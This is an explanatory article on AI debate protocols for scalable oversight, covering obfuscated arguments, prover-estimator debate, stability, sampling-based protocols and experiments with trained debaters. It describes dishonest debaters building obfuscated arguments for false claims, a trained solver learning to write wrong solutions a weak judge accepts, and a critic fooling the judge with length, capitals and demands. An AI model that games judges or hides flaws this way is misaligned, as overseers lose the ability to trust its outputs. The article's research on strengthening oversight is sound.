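Suppose Alice, an AI system, has written a large change to a program, and Bob, a second system, looks for faults. Bob claims that a function returns the wrong value. Alice traces the function step by step, Bob disputes one step, and they eventually narrow the disagreement to which version of a library the program uses. A person can check that without understanding the rest. If each claim splits into q subclaims and this happens d times, the full argument has q^d parts, and the person judges only one of them. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the debaters can't write out the full argument because the version of a computation that people can judge may be far too long to produce, even when the AI system's own version is short.

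The 2018 proposal included a proof that debates can settle very hard questions, but the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which subclaim is false.

Prime numbers show what can go wrong without indistinguishability. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes. A fast test proves that x is not prime without revealing its factors, which would take far too long to find. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that each contains no factor of x. Exactly one of these subclaims is false, because the smaller factor lies in one of the ranges. Bob knows this, but if he disputes any of the other nine, Alice wins. To pick the false one reliably, he would have to be able to factor x.

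In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe running into this *obfuscated arguments problem* when people debated physics questions in front of human judges. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every question they were studying. In their recipe for defending a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true and argues for both "A" and "A implies F". If A is false, the first subclaim is wrong, and if A is true, the second is. Splitting each subclaim again in the same way gives four subclaims, exactly one of which is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 subclaims, and still only one is false.

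A judge can't reject every obfuscated argument, because some honest arguments look the same. A long proof fails if any step is wrong, so a dishonest critic can claim that a correct proof must contain a mistake somewhere without being able to say where, just as an honest critic of an obfuscated argument would. If the judge checks a few steps at random, those steps will almost certainly be correct in both cases.

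### The protocol round by round

Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected their protocol in July 2026, after three new co-authors found an error in the definition of stability that the main theorem relied on. The 2025 forum post by Brown-Cohen and Irving describes the older version. In the corrected version, Alice is the *prover* and Bob is the *estimator*. The game is zero-sum, and a number ρ, which measures how stable Alice's arguments have to be, also sets the size of the rewards.

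Alice first states whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is. The protocol then tosses a coin that comes up "true" with Bob's probability, and Alice receives 1/ρ^(d+1) if the result matches her answer.

The rounds count down from d to 1. Each examines a claim to which Bob has already given some probability p:

1. Alice states whether p is too high, too low or about right.
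2. She divides the claim into q subclaims. A fixed rule determines the answer to the claim from the answers to the subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each of the 2^q possible combinations of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination from Bob's distribution and applies the rule, which gives a result of 1 (true) or 0 (false). Alice receives (result − p)/ρ^k in round k if she said "too low", (p − result)/ρ^k if she said "too high", and nothing if she said "about right".
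5. Alice picks one subclaim. The next round examines it, using the probability that Bob has just given it.

In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and their answer replaces the result in step 4. The reward is no longer divided by anything. Alice has to supply her evidence for this claim without seeing the rest of the debate, so she can't adapt it to the path the debate took.

Alice therefore gains when Bob's probabilities are inconsistent. If he gave a claim 30% and his probabilities for the subclaims imply 80%, she gains 0.5/ρ^k on average by having said "too low". But she has to predict whether his first probability is too low or too high before she sees his new ones.

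### Why a dishonest prover gains nothing

In the prime-number example, Bob runs the fast test and gives the claim "x is prime" a probability of 0, without needing to find the factor. For the ten ranges, his distribution makes exactly one subclaim false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. The result in step 4 is then always 0, as he predicted, so Alice earns nothing in this round.

Each subclaim now has a probability of 90%. Suppose Alice has no idea which range contains the factor, and that a person could check a whole range. If she picks one and says "too low", the subclaim is true nine times out of ten and she gains 0.1, but the tenth time she loses 0.9. Her average reward is

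0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying "too high" also gives 0. In reality the ranges are too large to check, so Alice has to split her chosen range into ten smaller ones. Bob gives each of these 99%, which is again consistent with his earlier 90%. The opening coin always comes up "not prime", so Alice earns nothing there either. The honest answer would have earned her 1/ρ^(d+1).

Bob needs to give a distribution over combinations of true and false subclaims, not just ten separate probabilities. If he treated the subclaims as independent, each with a 90% chance of being true, all ten would be true 35% of the time. That contradicts the 0% he gave the main claim, and Alice could profit from it.

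The general proof fixes Alice's strategy and assumes that Bob's distributions satisfy outcome indistinguishability for outcomes with more than two values. The checkers are small computations that can consult Alice's strategy and see Bob's distribution for each case. No checker has an advantage above δ in distinguishing the true answers from a combination of answers drawn from that distribution.

If the protocol used the true answers instead of drawing a combination, Alice's average reward in a round would change by at most δ, because computing her reward is one of the tests. This holds for both the smaller rewards of early rounds and the larger rewards of late ones. With the true answers, the rule gives y, the true answer to the claim. Her reward is then based on y − p, the real error in Bob's previous probability, with a sign that depends on the direction she named.

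Alice can't profit from that error either. In the previous round, p was Bob's probability for the subclaim she picked. A checker can run Alice's strategy to find which subclaim she will pick and which direction she will name, then look up the answer to that subclaim. This answer averages p on combinations drawn from Bob's distribution and y on the true answers. If Alice could predict the sign of y − p well enough to gain more than δ on average, the checker could distinguish Bob's distribution from the true answers, contrary to the assumption. In effect, Alice's choices form a multicalibration test with weights of −1, 0 and 1.

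Alice can therefore gain at most 2δ on average in each round. In the opening, the coin agrees with her answer about as often as the truth does. Adding everything up gives

Alice's average reward ≤ P(her answer is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is about 2dδ. Apart from η, she earns only what her correct answers are worth. This guarantee, called *soundness*, doesn't require her arguments to be stable or anybody to know the answers to her subclaims.

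### An estimator that exists but that nobody can build this way

The proof still has to show that such a Bob exists and isn't much larger than Alice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct one with a version of audit-and-update. Bob starts by assigning equal probability to each of the |Z| = 2^q possible combinations. Each update uses a test that distinguishes his distribution from the true answers with an advantage of at least δ. The update shifts his probability for each combination slightly, in proportion to the test's value on that combination and in the direction that reduces the advantage. It then replaces the resulting numbers with the closest valid probability distribution.

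This is *online gradient descent*, a method that takes small downhill steps on a loss that may change every time. Here the loss at each step is the advantage of whichever test succeeded. A standard theorem about the method limits the number of steps. The squared-distance argument for audit-and-update gives the same kind of limit. With a step size of s, an update lowers the average squared distance between Bob's distribution and the truth by at least

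2sδ − s²|Z|,

because a test takes values between −1 and 1 on each of the |Z| combinations. Choosing s = δ/|Z| makes this δ²/|Z|. The squared distance starts below 1, so there are at most |Z|/δ² updates. Each one evaluates a test on all |Z| combinations, so the finished Bob has size O(|Z|²/δ²), counting each use of a test as one step.

For δ = 0.1, this is at most 800 updates and 6,400 evaluations with three subclaims, and about 100,000 updates and 100 million evaluations with ten. The tests used in debate also run Alice several times, and Bob has to write out his whole distribution, which raises the total to O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²), where n is the length of the question. The computation for the method in *Beyond Bernoulli* grows more slowly with the number of combinations, but it also grows with the logarithm of the number of strategies Alice might have. For a neural network, this logarithm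 is roughly the number of weights.

This construction can't be run, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues state. Finding a successful test means comparing Bob's distribution with the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute. A hospital can follow the same steps because its files record who survived, but here there is no such record of the true answers. The lemma proves only that for any fixed Alice, there is some Bob of limited size whose probabilities Alice can't tell from the truth. It doesn't show that training would find him. In training, the only real answers come from the person in the last round, and the consistency rewards have to carry that information back up to the main claim.

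The Bob in the proof also consists largely of copies of Alice's strategy, so Bob has to change if Alice's strategy does. In the forum discussion, a commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the mistake is and Bob doesn't. Geoffrey Irving replied that the theory assumes both have the same knowledge, as they would if they were copies of one model. If Alice is a stronger model, she may be able to steer an argument in ways that Bob can't counter.

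### Stability and the honest prover

The protocol must also reward an Alice who tells the truth, even when Bob lies. This guarantee, called *completeness*, relies on stability. An argument is *ρ-stable* if small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the claim. More exactly, whenever a combination of answers to the subclaims is drawn from a distribution in which each answer, considered separately, is wrong with probability at most ε, the rule must give the wrong result with probability at most ρε.

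Suppose a claim is true if more than half of 60 studies support it, and 40 do. At least ten of the 40 would have to be unsound to overturn the majority. Bob can always overturn it by picking ten of the 40 at random to be unsound, so each has a 25% chance of being picked. An error of 1/4 on each subclaim is enough to change the result with certainty, so ρ is 4. If instead every subclaim has to be true, making one false at random is enough, and ρ equals the number of subclaims.

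| Argument | Smallest ρ |
|---|---|
| Majority, 54 of 60 studies support the claim | 2.25 |
| Majority, 40 of 60 support it | 4 |
| All ten steps must be right | 10 |
| Majority, 50 of 99 support it | 50 |

The original definition limited conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that each subclaim is true given the answers to the earlier ones. Bob's distribution over the 40 studies breaks any such limit, because if the first 30 turn out to be sound, the last ten are certain to be unsound. The corrected definition covers his distribution, because each study on its own is still 75% likely to be sound.

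Suppose Bob lies about the 40 supporting studies in a debate with a single split, so that d = 1 and ρ = 4. He gives the main claim 0%, which deprives Alice of the 1/16 she would have earned in the opening. She says "too low". If Bob then gave the true answers for the studies, he would contradict himself and lose 1/4. He can avoid this by declaring a random quarter of the supporting studies unsound, but then he gives each one a 75% chance of being sound when all of them are. Alice picks one and says "too low", and when the person confirms that it is sound, she earns 1/4, four times what she would have earned if Bob had been honest.

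The same happens in longer debates. Suppose Alice always tells the truth and picks the subclaim on which Bob's error is largest, and let e_k be his error on the claim examined in round k. Lying gains him at most e_d/ρ^(d+1) in the opening. In round k, stability limits his gain to

(ρ · e_(k−1) − e_k)/ρ^k = e_(k−1)/ρ^(k−1) − e_k/ρ^k,

and in the last round he loses e_0. When we add these up, everything cancels except e_d/ρ^(d+1) − e_d/ρ^d, which can't be positive. Bob therefore does best by telling the truth, and Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1). The rewards have to grow by a factor of ρ each round so that the penalty when Bob is finally caught outweighs everything he gained earlier.

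Alice also has to know the correct answer to every subclaim in her argument, a condition called *provability*. If she has one stable argument of this kind, it doesn't matter that unstable ones exist too, because training should teach her to use the stable one.

### What training would have to reach

Brown-Cohen and colleagues combine the two guarantees using a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds as well as possible. Alice has to commit first because the proof can construct a suitable Bob only once her strategy is fixed.

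Suppose Alice answers a fraction γ of questions wrongly. A good response from Bob limits her average reward to about (1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1), while an honest strategy would give her about 1/ρ^(d+1). So if her reward is close to the best she could get, γ must be small. The theorem shows that she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly if each player is within ε/ρ^(d+1) of the best they could do and provability and stability almost always hold.

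This condition is hard to meet. With ρ = 4, three splits and ε = 0.02, Alice is right more than 90% of the time, but only if both players are within 0.00008 of their best possible average reward, even though a single last round can give a reward of almost 1. The paper recommends updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always trains against a Bob who has nearly adapted to her current strategy.

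The computation needed for the estimator is another obstacle. A useful guarantee requires η to be below 1/ρ^(d+1), and the bound on Bob's size then grows with the debate's depth d as ρ^(2d). Reading the whole argument takes about q^d steps, so for deep debates the bound is smaller than that only if ρ² is less than q. With ρ = 4, each round must have more than 16 subclaims, which makes the factor of 2^(3q) larger than 10^15. A better construction might need a much smaller Bob, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how small he could be.

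The guarantee also holds only on average. Bob's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth over the whole distribution of questions, but Alice may be wrong on a particular question and still win. An average guarantee is enough to make honesty the best policy in training, but not to let someone settle a single question by watching one debate.

### Are true arguments stable?

Beth Barnes, who had led the earlier experiments with Christiano, praised the technical work in a comment on the forum post but thought it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A judge can always achieve soundness by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was to do this without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same, and Barnes did not think the new protocol solved the original examples. Any argument in which errors accumulate, such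 as a proof that needs every step to be right, fails the stability condition.

Barnes was commenting on the 2025 definition. The corrected definition allows errors to grow by a factor of ρ in each round, so it admits a ten-step proof with ρ = 10. Barnes's objection still holds, but it is now about the reward for honesty, which shrinks by a factor of ten per round when ρ = 10. This is no better than checking steps at random.

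Irving agreed with Barnes and hoped for more experiments with human participants and for datasets designed to expose obfuscation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend stability as a natural requirement when the evidence is a person's imprecise judgement, since people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on many uncertain subclaims all being exactly right. For mathematics, where long chains of steps are normal, they suggest that debaters write proofs a computer can check and use debate only for the rest. Brown-Cohen and Irving also note that, under the original definition, a stable argument exists whenever there are enough independent pieces of evidence. They leave open whether a judge could tell that the evidence is independent.

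Much therefore depends on how often AI systems can give a stable argument for what they know. Barnes and Christiano expected that many important decisions would have no such argument. An expert's confidence often comes from experience with similar problems, and an explanation a layperson could follow might be long and fragile even when the expert is right. To measure this, Jacob Pfau suggested having two debaters who can see a textbook proof argue about whether the proof uses a certain theorem, in front of a judge who can't see it. The debaters would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and Pfau did not know what independent evidence for such claims would look like.

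### Sampling subclaims instead of estimating them

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol by Brown-Cohen and the co-authors who had corrected the theorem. It starts from the observation that the smallest ρ for which an argument is stable equals the argument's *fractional block sensitivity*, which complexity theorists already knew how to calculate.

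The sensitivity is the smallest total weight the subclaims can have if no weight is negative and every set of subclaims whose reversal would change the result has a total weight of at least 1. For the 40 supporting studies out of 60, a weight of 1/10 each is enough, because overturning the majority takes at least ten of them. These weights add up to 4, the same as ρ.

In the new protocol, Alice divides a claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. If her answers don't imply what she said about the claim, she loses. Bob then calculates the weights. If they sum to more than the permitted ρ, Alice loses because her argument is too sensitive. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and the debate continues with that one. A person judges the last subclaim, and Alice wins if her answer matches the person's.

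If Alice is wrong about the main claim, the subclaims she is wrong about must together change the result, so their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ. Bob therefore picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. The same holds at every level, so a debate with d levels ends on a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1/64, and about 290 debates are enough to catch a false claim 99% of the time. An honest Alice who knows the answers and has a stable argument never loses, so a single loss shows a problem with her answers or her argument.

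This protocol handles the same class of stable problems as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantees are stronger because they hold for each question separately, not just on average. Honesty is also a *dominant strategy*, meaning each player does best by following the protocol whatever the other does. Bob's strategy no longer depends on Alice's, which should make training easier. In the prime-number example, Alice's argument has a sensitivity of 10, so if the limit is 4, she loses before anybody looks for a factor. An honest ten-step proof would also lose, so the protocol doesn't answer Barnes's objection. It rejects every argument that might be obfuscated, which she said a judge could do.

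Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgement is a *black box*, meaning that the only way to learn a person's answer is to ask. In the example of the 40 studies, if ten drawn at random are secretly unsound and a checker may ask about m studies, the chance that it asks about any of the ten is at most m/4. So for any strategy the checker uses, there is some set of ten unsound studies that changes the result, but that the checker misses entirely with probability at least 1 − m/4. With d levels, the 4 in these bounds is replaced by ρ^d. A checker that is right at least 90% of the time needs at least 0.8 · ρ^d questions, or 52 when ρ^d is 64. This holds even if an honest Bob helps and the checker can see the whole argument, as long as every part of the argument needs a separate question.

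### What is left for indistinguishability to do?

For stable problems, Bob only needs to know how strongly the conclusion depends on each subclaim. He doesn't need probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth. He may have to consider up to 2^q sets of subclaims to calculate these weights, but simple rules such as a majority have a short formula. Unlike the estimator in the lemma, he doesn't need access to any true answers.

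*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that some problems don't need a second debater. Its method applies to a long computation that consults human judgement many times and whose result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the answers change. A single prover commits to all the questions and answers, and a person checks a random selection. If more than 1% of the answers are wrong, 300 random checks will find a wrong one about 95% of the time. The most efficient version needs only about 1/ε checks, ignoring constants, but it relies on cryptography and so protects only against provers with limited computing power. Li and colleagues point out that this robustness is a special case of low sensitivity, with equal weights, although the single-prover method also requires a full description of the computation in advance.

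Indistinguishability could still help with unstable arguments. The lower bound assumes that the debaters can't predict a person's answers without asking, but a trained model may have learned to predict many of them. Li and colleagues ask whether some protocol could get past the lower bound by letting Bob exploit Alice's limited computing power. An estimator whose probabilities Alice can't tell from the truth exploits that limitation, but nobody has yet used one to build a protocol that accepts honest unstable arguments.

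Unlike sampling, an estimator also produces a probability for the main claim. A team deciding whether to accept a change to a pacemaker's software could use that probability if it passes tests relevant to their decision. The lemma guarantees only that it passes tests built from Alice's strategy.

### Experiments with trained debaters

The largest experiment on debate training doesn't use an estimator. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. In one version, Alice wrote a solution and the judge decided whether it was right. In another, Bob criticised the solution first. Without Bob, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, as Alice learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With Bob, accuracy reached 74.7% and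 stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

Bob also learned to fool the judge. In early runs without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited him to 150 words. Even then, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's summary, he used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution. An estimator can't do this, because he contributes only numbers. The experiment supports the general idea of training against an opponent, but it doesn't test recursion or indistinguishability.

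In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated debate training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting those that did best with a judge. Adding a critic often helped, but selecting the strongest critiques instead of typical ones barely changed the solutions' accuracy. The group left protocols that split problems into subclaims for future work.

One published study, *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), trained a prover and an estimator. It used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to debate multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. Stronger commercial models replaced the human judge. After every batch of debates, the estimator trained on the judge's answers to the subclaims, using squared error. The prover trained after every fifth batch and was rewarded for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers.

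Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's squared error fluctuated without a clear downward trend, and the smallest model's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover hardly changed from its starting point, and its average reward was negative or close to zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout.

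Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives at equilibrium don't guarantee that training will reach the equilibrium, and that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. Their evidence about scale is weak, because the models were small, the debates were shallow, and a prover that can't write relevant subclaims gives an estimator little to learn from. The estimator also had the advantage of training directly on the judge's answers to subclaims, which it couldn't do for questions nobody can answer. The study included no arguments with hidden mistakes, so it didn't test the protocol's main purpose. Guan and Hou propose to first train an estimator on clean subclaims until it is well calibrated, then let the prover adapt to it, and only then try deep arguments with mistakes that are hard to find.
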